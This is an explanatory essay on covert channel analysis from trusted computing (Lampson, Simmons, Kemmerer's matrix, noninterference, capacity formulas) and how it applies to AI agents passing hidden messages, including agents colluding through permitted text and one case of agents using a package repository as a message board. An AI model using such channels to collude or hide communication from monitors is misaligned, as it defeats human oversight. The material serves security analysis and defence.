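# What covert channel analysis in trusted computing teaches about hidden AI communication

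## Confinement, covert channels and hidden messages between AI agents

A covert channel is a path by which information passes between two parties in violation of a system's security policy. Lampson (1973) introduced the term in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asking how a customer can give confidential data to someone else's program and be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Over the next twenty years, the people who evaluated secure operating systems for the US government worked out how to find, measure and limit covert channels and record their use. The same question now arises with AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act on a user's behalf. Many agents share machines and storage and write to each other in free text, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents used a package repository as a message board.

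Lampson's setting has a customer, a service program and the service's owner. Suppose the service is a tax calculator on a shared computer. Ordinary access control can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program has to read her income to do its job. If it calculates wrongly, she has the bad output as evidence, but if it leaks her income to the owner, she still gets a correct tax return and no sign of the leak.

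Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the service writing a file into its owner's directory or sending him a message. Leaks through the bill are harder to prevent, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can choose an amount whose last digits encode part of the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, the customer must calculate the bill herself from a published specification, and the service can only accept the result or refuse the job. He pointed out that industrial purchase orders already work this way.

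Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it completely. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical, since even a request to the operating system is a call. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could produce a complete list for a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested bounding how much information it can carry.

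### Kinds of channel

In a storage channel, the sender changes some stored state and the receiver reads it, directly or indirectly. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls encountering his first one at MITRE, a US defence research organisation. A process that handled secrets could use up the disk quota, and a process with a lower clearance could detect that the space was gone. Millen had just proved that the system satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard formal model of military secrecy. The proof dealt with access to files and other labelled objects, but the channel worked without that access.

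In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the time. Lampson's example is a service that varies how heavily it loads the computer while another program detects the changes in speed. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, finds no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels and keeps the distinction only because the official evaluation criteria used it.

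A channel is noiseless if every bit arrives correctly with probability 1. A disk quota that only the sender and receiver can touch would be noiseless. System load is noisy because other users' work also changes it. Noise slows a channel but doesn't close it, because the sender can add redundancy that lets the receiver correct errors. Lampson observed that, with a suitable code, the sender can get a message through using any nonzero effect on the system, however small.

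A side channel is a leak that the source of the information did not intend. *Seeds of SEED* (2021) uses the processor's power state to show how this differs from a covert channel. An attacker who taps the power supply can use it as a side channel to infer when a victim is running a heavy job such as a game. If the attacker also controls a program on the machine and has it work for a 1 and sleep for a 0, the same power supply becomes a covert channel. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) gives the usual names for the two ends of a covert channel, "trojan" and "spy"; a side channel has a victim in place of the trojan. *Time Protection* (2018) notes that a covert channel is the worst case for the rate of leakage because the two ends cooperate. A limit that holds against cooperating programs should therefore also hold for an unwitting victim on the same hardware.

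Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, so that nobody suspects it is there. Millen's example is a picture that carries text in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel, where a change is invisible. The parties are allowed to communicate, but what they may say is restricted. Lampson's bill is a similar case, since it is also a permitted message that can hide another. Lampson did not call it a covert channel because he reserved that term for things like system load that nobody had intended for communication, though the term is now used more broadly.

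### Trojan horses and mandatory policies

Evaluators adopted Lampson's idea of a trusted operating system and called it the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Nearly all applications run on top of the TCB and are untrusted. The evaluators assumed that the sender in a covert channel was a Trojan horse, which the National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) defines as a useful program with additional hidden functions that exploit the legitimate authorizations of whoever runs it. They assumed this because nobody can prove every application free of hostile code, Gligor argues, and moving all applications into the TCB would be just as impractical.

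The attack is laborious because someone has to implant the Trojan horse, which must then find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a receiver running at the same time, without setting off an alarm. Millen writes that for many years nobody would say whether anyone had tried it. Bob Morris then answered "Yes" at a workshop.

In the 1993 guide for the National Computer Security Center, the US body responsible for the government's evaluations, Gligor argues that covert channels exist only relative to a mandatory policy. Under a discretionary policy, users decide who may read their files, and any program they run has the same power. A Trojan horse in a text editor can therefore make a user's files readable to an outsider with an ordinary request, and the system cannot tell that the user did not want this. It would be pointless to ask whether the program could also leak the files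 through the disk quota. A mandatory policy consists of rules on information flow that the system enforces and that users and programs cannot change. Indirect routes such as the disk quota start to matter once these rules block the ordinary request.

The guide defines covert channels relative to a policy model M and its implementation in an operating system. A potential communication between two subjects of the implementation (roughly, two running programs) is covert if and only if M forbids any communication between the corresponding subjects of the model. The list of covert channels therefore depends on the policy. If M keeps two programs strictly apart, every path between them is covert, but if M lets messages flow from the first to the second because the second has the higher clearance, some of those paths become authorized. The definition also covers policies that protect the trustworthiness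 of data. In an example Gligor describes, the receiver is a Trojan horse in an accounts-payable program, which takes covert input from an untrusted user and prints cheques accordingly.

Read strictly, the definition excludes the bill, because the service is allowed to communicate with its owner about the charge. The Defense Department's evaluation criteria, the "Orange Book" of the 1980s, include it by defining a covert channel more broadly, as one that transfers information "in a manner that violates the system's security policy". This definition suits AI agents better, because much of what they exchange travels in permitted messages.

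### Who may tell whom what

The equivalent policy for agents has to specify what each agent may tell each of the others. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. They treat reading a record, sending it to a hosted service for processing, sharing the draft with a reviewing agent and delivering the result as separate decisions, so permission for one step, such as reading, does not grant permission for the next.

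Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, write out such a policy in full. It specifies each flow's sender, recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition for passing it on. Each of the benchmark's 144 cases has four agents and a table showing which recipient may have which item. When the system checked an item against the agents further down the line before releasing it, unauthorized disclosures fell by 85.8% to 94.1% compared with a baseline that judged each release only by its immediate recipient and what that recipient had already received. The system kept 93.6% to 96.1% of the baseline's task accuracy. Each case's table can serve as M. But the paper's threat model excludes covert encodings in permitted messages, so covert channel analysis would have to cover those.

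A policy of this kind is mandatory only if something other than the model enforces it. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another sought it. The models holding the information shared it with rightful recipients who needed to know, but also with recipients who had no right to it. Instructing a model to be discreet is therefore closer to discretionary control and has the weakness Gligor described.

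Several groups have put the enforcement outside the model. *SPA* (2026) applies the Bell–LaPadula rule, that sensitive data must not reach unauthorized destinations. It also applies the Biba model, the counterpart for integrity, which says that untrusted data must not steer actions that need trustworthy input. One approach *SPA* describes combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen and blocks any tool call that would break the rules. This is safe but coarse, because if a secret key and a public web page enter the same model, nobody can work out precisely which parts of the output depend on the key. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) lists that calculation as an open challenge.

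In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attach fixed labels to agents and tools. Their system stopped every attack in their benchmarks, but they assume that agents overstep their authority only when hostile outside input prompts them to. An evaluator in 1993 would have assumed that a program might overstep its authority without such input.

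### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, devised the standard model of two parties communicating under surveillance. Two accomplices in separate cells need to plan an escape. The warden will carry their messages only if he can read everything and it looks innocent. The prisoners accept and look for a way to communicate secretly within the messages he approves. A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active warden may also alter them.

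*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the story to arms control in 1978, when the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. Such authentication leaves room for hidden information. In the simplest case in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same approved message. The warden finds the text he expected whichever one he decrypts, but a receiver who can tell the two ciphertexts apart learns one extra bit.

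Simmons also showed that if the prisoners use r bits for authentication and divert l of them to the secret message, r − l bits remain to protect them against forgeries, and the open message loses nothing. The prisoners can make the warden's chance of noticing as small as his chance of breaking the cipher. Reading every word does not help him, because the information lies in the choice between two forms of the same content. Most English sentences can be written in far more than two ways.

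### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory gives these leaks a common unit. The entropy of a random quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since the observer can usually guess. If Lampson's service can choose among a hundred equally plausible amounts for a bill, each bill can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

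Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when the observer sees something else, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the sender flips a fair coin and signals the result, and noise reverses the signal one time in ten. A receiver who sees "heads" is 90% sure the coin landed heads, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The signal has conveyed 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

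Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with arbitrarily few errors. When each use of the channel is independent of the last, as here, capacity equals the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities achieves. The fair coin is the best choice here, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per signal, or 5.3 bits per second at ten signals a second. If a defender adds noise until three signals in ten arrive reversed, capacity drops to 0.12 bits per signal. It reaches zero only when half the signals arrive reversed, because what the receiver sees then no longer depends on what was sent.

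Evaluators usually said "bandwidth" when they meant a channel's information rate in bits per second, which Gligor calls an abuse of terminology. Whether a given rate is dangerous depends on the secret. Millen mentions a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel running at one bit per second would leak in under nine minutes.

### Endpoints that nobody programmed

In a classical covert channel, a person writes the Trojan horse and agrees with whoever writes the receiver on what each signal means. An analyst with both programs could in principle work out the code from their source. An AI model is a learned endpoint, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and it has no complete specification. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that tasks which reward cooperation can generally be solved by several equally good conventions. Two models trained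 together might come to use one phrasing for "yes" and another for "no", or the reverse. The choice depends on details such as the random starting values or a bias in the training data, so an outsider who cannot rerun the training can neither predict the convention nor reproduce it. An analyst can certify code that an agent writes, but that code is only part of the agent. Tools for interpreting a network's internals reveal a channel only where those internals are legible.

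The old limits on capacity still hold, because they already allowed for any code the two ends might use, whether or not a person wrote it. However, Schroeder de Witt's work on a strategic version of Lampson's problem disputes how much protection a small capacity gives. Evaluators also never relied on reading the Trojan horse, because they analyzed the trusted base instead. The difficulty arises when an auditor has to tell from the messages themselves whether two agents are colluding, or when a model is inside the boundary, for instance to summarize one agent's report before another agent sees it. That model is part of the trusted computing base, but nobody has a specification to check it against.

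## A directory that leaks one bit, and how evaluators found such channels

The upgraded directory is a simple covert channel that evaluators could find by examining the trusted base alone. It appears in versions of UNIX that enforce a mandatory policy and needs only the ordinary operations for creating and deleting files and directories.

Suppose a system has two security levels, Low and High, and its policy forbids any flow from High to Low. A user logs in at Low and creates a directory inside one of his Low directories, but labels the new one High. This is called an upgraded directory, and it lets him keep secret files in the same tree as unclassified ones. He has to create it from Low because this adds an entry to the Low parent directory, and a High process that wrote there would be passing information to Low. For the same reason, only a Low process can delete it. High processes can create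 and delete files inside it.

The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channel analysis shows how a Trojan horse at High can use this arrangement to signal to a receiver at Low:

1. The receiver creates an upgraded directory.
2. The Trojan horse creates a file in it to send a 1, or leaves it empty to send a 0.
3. The receiver tries to delete the directory with the UNIX operation rmdir, which fails if the directory still contains anything.
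4. The receiver records a 1 if rmdir fails and a 0 if it succeeds. After a 0, it creates the directory again.

The channel is noiseless because nobody else's activity affects whether this private directory is empty. *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation in Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a test of this channel on Secure Xenix, a hardened version of UNIX for personal computers. The two processes used four directories at a time so they could take turns less often, and sent the eight bits 01100011, which stand for the letter "c". The designers had added a delay to slow the channel, and it ran at half a bit per second, so the letter took about sixteen seconds.

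All the access checks work correctly. The Trojan horse writes only to a High directory, and the receiver changes only a Low one. The leak comes from the rule that rmdir fails on a non-empty directory. To apply that rule, the system has to check the contents of a High directory for a Low process, and it then returns the result to that process. Multics, an older time-sharing system, had no such rule. A user could delete a directory along with everything under it, so the deletion succeeded whether or not the directory held any files and gave the Low process no information.

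UNIX could adopt the Multics rule, but existing programs may depend on the old one. A clean-up program might call rmdir on every directory it finds, relying on the command to fail on those still in use. Under the Multics rule, it would delete people's files. Abolishing upgraded directories, or hiding directories from users altogether, would also change what UNIX is. The guide therefore treats this channel as having a justification for staying. It distinguishes such channels from "unjustifiable" ones, which developers should remove, and "fundamental" ones, which appear in any system whose programs share hardware such as a processor.

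### A variable and the operations on it

To search for channels systematically, evaluators needed a general description of one. The guide represents a channel as a variable inside the trusted computing base, a set of operations that alter it, and a set that let a process view it, used in a way that gets around the mandatory policy. Viewing can be indirect. The receiver in the example never sees a list of files, but it can infer from the outcome of rmdir whether there are any.

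For the upgraded directory, the variable is the directory's list of entries. Operations that add or remove a file alter the list, and only rmdir views it directly. According to the guide, about ten to forty operations can typically alter or view each variable in UNIX. If A operations alter a variable and V operations view it, they can form up to V × A channels. Gligor estimates that testing every combination in a UNIX-like system would take about 3,000 test programs, many of them redundant. He recommends testing one instance of each channel and showing by analysis that the same countermeasure covers its other instances.

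### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a way to find these combinations on paper. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. An R means the operation references the attribute, so the operation's behaviour can depend on it, and an M means the operation modifies the attribute. When the system is described only in English, Kemmerer suggests looking for keywords such as "if" and "checks", which usually introduce something the operation references, and "set" and "replace", which usually introduce something it modifies.

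A matrix for the upgraded directory needs three rows and four columns:

| Attribute | Create directory | Create file in it | Delete file from it | Remove directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the directory exists | R, M | R | R | R, M |
| Which files it contains | (R), M | R, M | R, M | R |
| Its security level | (R), M | R | R | (R), M |

The entries in brackets are indirect references, which the analyst adds in a step called transitive closure. If operation A references an attribute that operation B can modify, whatever B referenced when it made the change may affect what A does, so the analyst adds an R for that in A's column too. For example, creating a directory fails if the name is already in use. That can depend on whether an earlier rmdir succeeded, which depends on whether the directory contained files. Removing rmdir's error message would therefore not close the channel, because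 the receiver could still learn whether the directory contained files by trying to create it again and seeing whether the name was free.

The analyst then looks at every row that contains both an R and an M. Only Low processes can create or remove the directory, so only they can change whether it exists and what level it has. Information about these two attributes flows from Low to Low or from Low to High, which the policy permits, so Kemmerer labels such entries L for "legal". But High processes can change which files the directory contains, and Low processes can use two of the operations that reference this attribute. Kemmerer labels those entries P for a potential channel. His other labels are N, when the receiver learns nothing useful, and S, when the sender and receiver are the same process.

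A storage channel must meet four conditions. Both processes must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to start communicating and keep their steps in order. The analyst can use the matrix to quickly eliminate attributes that fail any of the first three. Checking the fourth requires devising a scenario like the four steps above, which Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight into the system.

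Kemmerer's own example is a small file system with eight operations. Several processes may have a file open for reading at once, but no process can lock it for writing until they have all closed it. A process that may only read the file can therefore signal to one that may only write it. The sender opens the file or leaves it closed, and the receiver tries to lock it. Kemmerer also applied the method to the design of a real system, a secure network front end, and found several storage and timing channels. The designers then changed the front end to block the channels or slow them down.

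The matrix works with any available description of the system, whether English prose, a formal specification or program code, but it can miss whatever the description leaves out. Kemmerer's example is the list of processes that have a file open. The English description sets no maximum size for the list, but in a real system the list may fill up, and a full list can carry a signal. He claims only that the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel.

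A comparison in the National Computer Security Center's guide shows how much analysts can miss when they work from a poor description of a system. Analysts used the Xenix reference manuals to draw up a matrix for three file system variables, and an automated tool then analyzed the source code of Secure Xenix for the same variables. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations that the analysts had found in the manuals, more than half of the R and M entries came only from the code.

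Sources differ on whether the method extends to timing channels. UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, presents it as a method for storage channels only, but Kemmerer used it on a timing channel by adding a row for the system clock and an operation that lets a process give up the processor early. According to the guide, the matrix applies to timing channels in principle but gives no specific help in finding them.

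### Information-flow analysis

Another approach is to trace how information moves through the text of a specification or program. The assignment a := b moves information from b to a. A condition can also move information. After the statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" runs, someone who sees w may be able to work out whether v equals k, even though v is never copied into w. The analyst gives every variable a security level and requires the destination of each flow to have a level at least as high as the source. This produces a list of formulas to prove, usually with the help of a theorem prover. Any formula the analyst cannot prove points to a possible channel.

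The relevant part of rmdir amounts to "if the directory is empty then result := success else result := failure". Information flows from the directory's contents, which are High, to a result that the system returns to a Low process. The formula for this flow holds only if Low is at least as high as High, so it cannot be proved, and the analysis flags the statement.

The method misses no flow in the text it covers, but it produces many false alarms. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, the tool left 68 formulas unproved, but only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool, Ina Flow, reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of them were false.

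False alarms arise because a purely syntactic tool needs a fixed level for every variable, and many variables inside an operating system have none. The guide's example is msgget, the Secure Xenix operation that processes use to obtain a message queue. An internal variable records the status of each queue, and the variable's level depends on which process is calling. The tool cannot prove the formula for this variable, so it reports an illegal flow. But the code applies the mandatory access checks before a process can change the variable and before another can learn anything from it, so no information flows illegally.

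A refinement of the method avoids this problem by applying the policy only after the analyst knows the levels of the objects on each path. Applying the refined method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. A later tool automated much of the work, but part of the tool has to be adapted to each system's interpretation of the policy.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined what it would mean for one process to have no effect on the outputs another process receives. They modeled the trusted base as a machine that receives a request from a process, changes its internal state and returns an output to that process.

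Let X and Y be two processes, and let w be any sequence of inputs that ends with an input from Y. Write Y(w) for the output that Y receives for that last input if the machine began in its initial state. Write w/X for the same sequence after deleting every input from X. In the National Computer Security Center's statement of the definition, X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

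If this equation always holds, Y sees exactly what it would have seen if X had never done anything, so X cannot send Y any information.

The upgraded directory fails the test after three inputs. Let X be the Trojan horse at High and Y the receiver at Low. In the sequence w, Y creates the directory, X creates a file in it, and Y tries to remove the directory but gets an error. Without X's input, Y creates the directory and removes it successfully. Y's final outputs differ, so X interferes with Y. Under the Multics rule, both sequences would end in success.

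The definition covers every sequence because an input's effect may appear much later. A system that passed X's inputs on to Y after a long delay would still have a channel. Checking infinitely many sequences one at a time is impossible, but it is also unnecessary because the machine's current state contains everything about its past that can affect its next output. Two states are Y-equivalent if Y gets the same output from both for any request it makes, and if any input takes both to states that are again Y-equivalent. In their 1984 "unwinding theorem," Goguen and Meseguer proved that X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X takes every state to one that is Y-equivalent to it.

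To use the theorem, the analyst labels each state variable with a security level and treats two states as equivalent for Y if they agree on every variable that Y is cleared to see. The analyst must then prove three properties, where X stands for any process at a higher level than Y:

- The values that the system returns to Y depend only on variables visible to Y.
- An input from X cannot change any variable visible to Y.
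- Any input takes equivalent states to equivalent states, which means that hidden variables cannot affect visible ones.

For the upgraded directory, the analyst would label the list of files High and the existence of the directory Low. Creating a file changes only the High variable, so the middle property holds, but the other two fail. The value rmdir returns to the Low process depends on the hidden files. Those files also determine whether the directory still exists afterwards, which is a Low variable. Hiding the error message would fix the first failure but not the second, as the shared resource matrix also showed.

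The method avoids the false alarms of syntactic analysis because the analyst tries to prove that information cannot flow, and the guide calls it "optimistic" for the same reason. It works better on parts of the trusted base that should be isolated from each other than on a kernel, where many operations share many variables and most proofs would fail. Applying it by hand to a large system may be impractical, and in 1993 no automated tools could handle one.

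Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the same high-level design, for Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. They compared the methods' strengths and weaknesses and drew up criteria for an ideal tool. Computer security courses still cover these methods. For example, UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) lists both as ways to detect covert channels, along with information-flow analysis and covert flow trees, which set out possible sequences of operations as the branches of a tree.

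### Potential and real channels

Searching a specification or program turns up some potential channels that cannot be used. For example, UNIX has separate operations for reading and writing a file, but both call the same internal function and pass it a value indicating which operation is in use. An analyst who studies only that function will find flows that occur when the value means "write". The read operation can never trigger these flows, so they cannot be part of a channel that depends on reading.

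The National Computer Security Center's guide sets out this distinction for Secure Xenix in two tables of operations and shared variables. A capital A means a sender can use the operation to encode a signal in the variable, and a capital V means a receiver can use the operation to detect one. Lower-case letters mark operations that alter or view the variable in a way that is useless for signalling. A real channel needs both a capital A and a capital V for the same variable.

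One of the guide's tables covers channels that work by exhausting a resource, such as the file table, which has a limited number of entries for open files. A sender can fill the file table by creating or opening files, and a receiver that then tries to open one gets an error. Fork, the operation that starts a new process, also alters the file table, because the new process shares its parent's open files and the system updates a count for each of them. But fork adds no entries, so a sender cannot use it to fill the table, and the guide marks it with a small a. An analyst who treated the count as a separate variable would reach the same conclusion about the channel without needing the small a.

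The other table covers channels in which the sender changes a count without exhausting anything. The operation ustat reports the number of free disk blocks and the number of free inodes, the records that UNIX keeps for each file. A sender can change either number with creat, the operation for creating files. It uses an inode if the file is new, but if the file already exists, it empties the file, which frees disk blocks and leaves the number of inodes unchanged. The operation chsize, which changes a file's size, can raise the number of free blocks only when it shrinks a file. An analyst therefore has to find the right starting state and parameters before calling a channel real, and the same details affect any estimate of its rate.

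People still had to determine which potential channels were real, even with the automated tools of the early 1990s. The guide considers this manageable because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows through the interface. Most of the labour goes into finding the potential channels among those flows.

### The Orange Book's requirements

The Orange Book ranked systems from division D at the bottom to division A at the top, and required covert channel analysis from class B2 upward. A developer seeking a B2 rating had to conduct a "thorough search" for storage channels. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1, the highest class, also required formal methods. No class prescribed a particular search method.

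The National Computer Security Center's guide explains how developers should meet these requirements. For B2, they should search the reference manuals and the descriptive top-level specification, which describes the trusted base's interface in ordinary language. The criteria did not require a search of the source code, but the guide recommends one because the Xenix comparison showed how much an informal description can miss. For B3, developers should work out scenarios that include every independent source of timing in the system, such as the main processor and the input and output processors. For A1, they should apply the chosen method to a formal specification and also analyze the source code, unless matching the specification to the code already covers that analysis.

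The search also had to be repeatable, because the developer carried it out and a separate team had to judge whether it was thorough. The guide rules out ad hoc, undocumented methods that evaluators cannot repeat on test cases of their own choosing. With a shared resource matrix, an evaluator could repeat part of the search by picking an operation, filling in its column from the same documents and comparing the result with the developer's.

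Every method therefore depends on a specification or the source code of the shared system, or at least a manual, and a gap in that material can hide a channel. When analysts compared SCOMP's formal specification with its code, they found a significant amount of code with no counterpart in the specification. It included code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring, which seemed irrelevant to the security policy but could contain variables that processes might use to signal. Even complete source code leaves out the hardware, so the guide also calls for an analysis of processor instructions and the registers visible to programs.

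None of the methods requires the sender's code, so an evaluator could show that the upgraded directory leaked, and recommend what to do about it, before anyone had written a program to exploit the leak.

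## Two processes sharing a processor, and how to compute their signalling rate

Changing one rule of UNIX would close the upgraded directory channel, but no such change can close the channels that arise when High and Low processes share a processor. The processor runs one process at a time, so the operating system gives each process a turn, called a quantum, while the others wait. A process with a clock can time its wait and learn something about what another process has been doing.

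The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide describes two such channels, using names from Huskamp's 1978 Berkeley dissertation. In the quantum-time channel, the sender encodes each bit by running for a shorter or longer part of its quantum before stopping, and the receiver reads the bit from how long it waits for its own turn. The sender has to stop before the quantum ends and be ready again when its next one begins, for example by setting an alarm and going to sleep. Quanta typically lasted 50 to 1,000 milliseconds, and according to the guide, 100 to 200 milliseconds is long enough for this. In a version taught at UC Davis, two virtual machines share a processor, and the sending machine either gives up its turn at once or uses all of it.

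In the interquantum-time channel, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a series of times. At each time, the sender runs to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0. The receiver tries to run at the same times and succeeds only when the sender is idle.

Machines with several processors have a similar channel, because the processors share a path to memory. An instruction that uses memory locks this path for at least one memory cycle, so the receiver can time a fixed set of such instructions to tell whether the sender is also using memory. Giving each processor its own cache reduces the contention but doesn't eliminate it. The guide classifies all three channels as fundamental.

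Developers could not remove every channel, so the Orange Book required them to determine each one's maximum bandwidth, either by measurement or by an engineering estimate. Most decisions about slowing or auditing a channel depended on that figure.

### The Tsai–Gligor estimate

Tsai and Gligor published a simple formula in 1988 for a noiseless channel that nobody else is disturbing:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

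Here b is the number of bits per transfer, which analysts nearly always took to be 1. Ts is the time the sender needs to set the shared variable, and Tr is the time the receiver needs to read it and get ready for the next bit. Tcs is the time for a context switch, in which the system stops one process and starts another. It counts twice because control must pass from the sender to the receiver and back. If setting and reading take 1 millisecond each and a switch takes 0.5, each bit takes 3 milliseconds and the channel carries about 333 bits per second.

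Ts and Tr are averages because the time for a bit can depend on the bit before it. In the upgraded directory channel, a sender that has just sent a 1 can send another by leaving its file in place, but to send a 1 after a 0 it must create a file. The National Computer Security Center's guide calculates the times for all four pairs of consecutive bits in two Secure Xenix channels on an IBM PS/2, where a context switch took 3 milliseconds. One is the upgraded directory channel. In the other, the sender fills the system's inode table or leaves room in it, and the receiver tries to open a file.

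| | Inode table | Upgraded directory |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send a 1 after a 1 | 18 ms | 3,026 ms |
| Time to send a 0 after a 1 | 18.4 ms | 468 ms |
| Time to send a 0 after a 0 | 18.2 ms | 446 ms |
| Time to send a 1 after a 0 | 30 ms | 3,056 ms |
| Average time | 21.15 ms | 1,749 ms |
| Tsai–Gligor estimate | 47.28 bits/s | 0.572 bits/s |

The directory channel is slow mainly because a failed rmdir took 3,020 milliseconds, while a successful one took 180. Most of the difference is presumably the delay the designers added.

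A plain average is correct only if the sender uses all four cases equally often, as it would with a random mixture of 0s and 1s. This assumption makes little difference for the inode table, but in the directory channel a 1 takes more than six times as long as a 0, so a sender could leak information faster with a code that used fewer 1s.

### Symbols that take different times

Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, describe a server that alternates between a queue of High jobs and a queue of Low jobs, spending one tick on each job. The sender signals a 0 by leaving the High queue empty, so that a Low job takes one tick, and a 1 by putting a job there, so that the Low job takes two. A sender that uses both equally often sends one bit every 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.667 bits per tick.

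In 1989, Millen adapted a method of Claude Shannon's, the founder of information theory, to find the best rate that any code could achieve. The method counts messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t ticks. Each message begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 messages for one to five ticks, and 89 for ten. A sender that picks one of 89 messages conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits, in ten ticks. The capacity is the value that log₂ N(t) / t approaches as t grows. For large t, N(t) grows like xᵗ for some x, and substituting this into the equation gives x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1. The largest root is the golden ratio, 1.618, so the channel can carry log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits, per tick.

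The same argument works for any set of symbols with durations t₁, t₂ and so on, provided that no duration depends on what came before. The capacity is log₂ x, where x is the largest root of

Σ x^(−tᵢ) = 1

The terms of the sum are also how often the best code uses each symbol. In the example, the sender should send a 0 about 62% of the time and a 1 about 38%. Each symbol then carries 0.96 bits instead of 1, but takes 1.38 ticks on average instead of 1.5.

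The gain over equal use is only 4% here, but it grows as the difference between the durations increases. Moskowitz and colleagues mention a channel whose symbols take 1 and 30 ticks. The best code uses the short symbol 92% of the time and carries 0.121 bits per tick, while equal use carries 0.065. An analyst who assumed equal use would underestimate the capacity by almost half. Overlooking a symbol also leads to an underestimate. If the sender in the first example could also stretch a reply to three ticks, the root would rise to 1.839 and the capacity to 0.879 bits per tick.

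In the Xenix channels, the time for a bit does depend on the bit before it. Millen's method represents such a channel as a graph with two states, one for each value of the last bit, and four transitions between them. Counting messages from each state gives two equations. If a and d are the times to repeat a 1 and a 0, and b and c are the times to change from one to the other, the equations have a solution when

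(1 − x^(−a))(1 − x^(−d)) = x^(−(b + c))

For the inode table, this gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second, less than 1% above the Tsai–Gligor estimate. For the upgraded directory, it gives 0.744 bits per second, 30% above the estimate. The guide prints 0.512 for the directory, but this must be a mistake, since the root it reports, 1.00051598, gives 0.744. A capacity of 0.512 would also be impossible, because a sender that used 0s and 1s equally often would achieve 0.572. To reach 0.744, the sender has to use the slow 1 only about one time in five.

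The guide reports that the rates from the two methods differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when 0s and 1s took similar times to send. It recommends Millen's method over the other, partly because analysts have to write out a realistic scenario for each transition, which prevents them from making different assumptions about set-up times. For class A1 systems, the guide suggests using Millen's method or another based on information theory.

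### Noise from other users

Both methods assume that every symbol arrives intact. But on a shared processor, another High user may submit a job while the sender stays idle to send a 0. The Low job then takes two ticks, and the receiver records a 1. The opposite error cannot happen in this model, because nothing makes a two-tick reply arrive early.

For a noisy channel, the capacity per tick is the largest achievable ratio of mutual information to average time:

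C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)

X is the symbol sent, Y is the symbol received and E(T) is the mean time per symbol. The sender chooses how often to use each symbol, which changes both parts of the ratio. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, point out that minimizing the time alone would lose information, because the sender would use too few different symbols.

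Suppose that one 0 in ten arrives late. The best the sender can do is to send 0s about 55% of the time. Each symbol then conveys 0.742 bits and takes 1.505 ticks on average, which gives 0.493 bits per tick, down from 0.694 without noise. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the answer also comes from an equation much like Millen's. If p is the probability that a 0 arrives on time and q = 1 − p, the capacity is log₂ x, where x is the positive root of

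p q^(q/p) x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1

Without noise, the coefficient of the first term is 1 and the equation is the same as before. When half of the 0s arrive late, the capacity is still 0.180 bits per tick.

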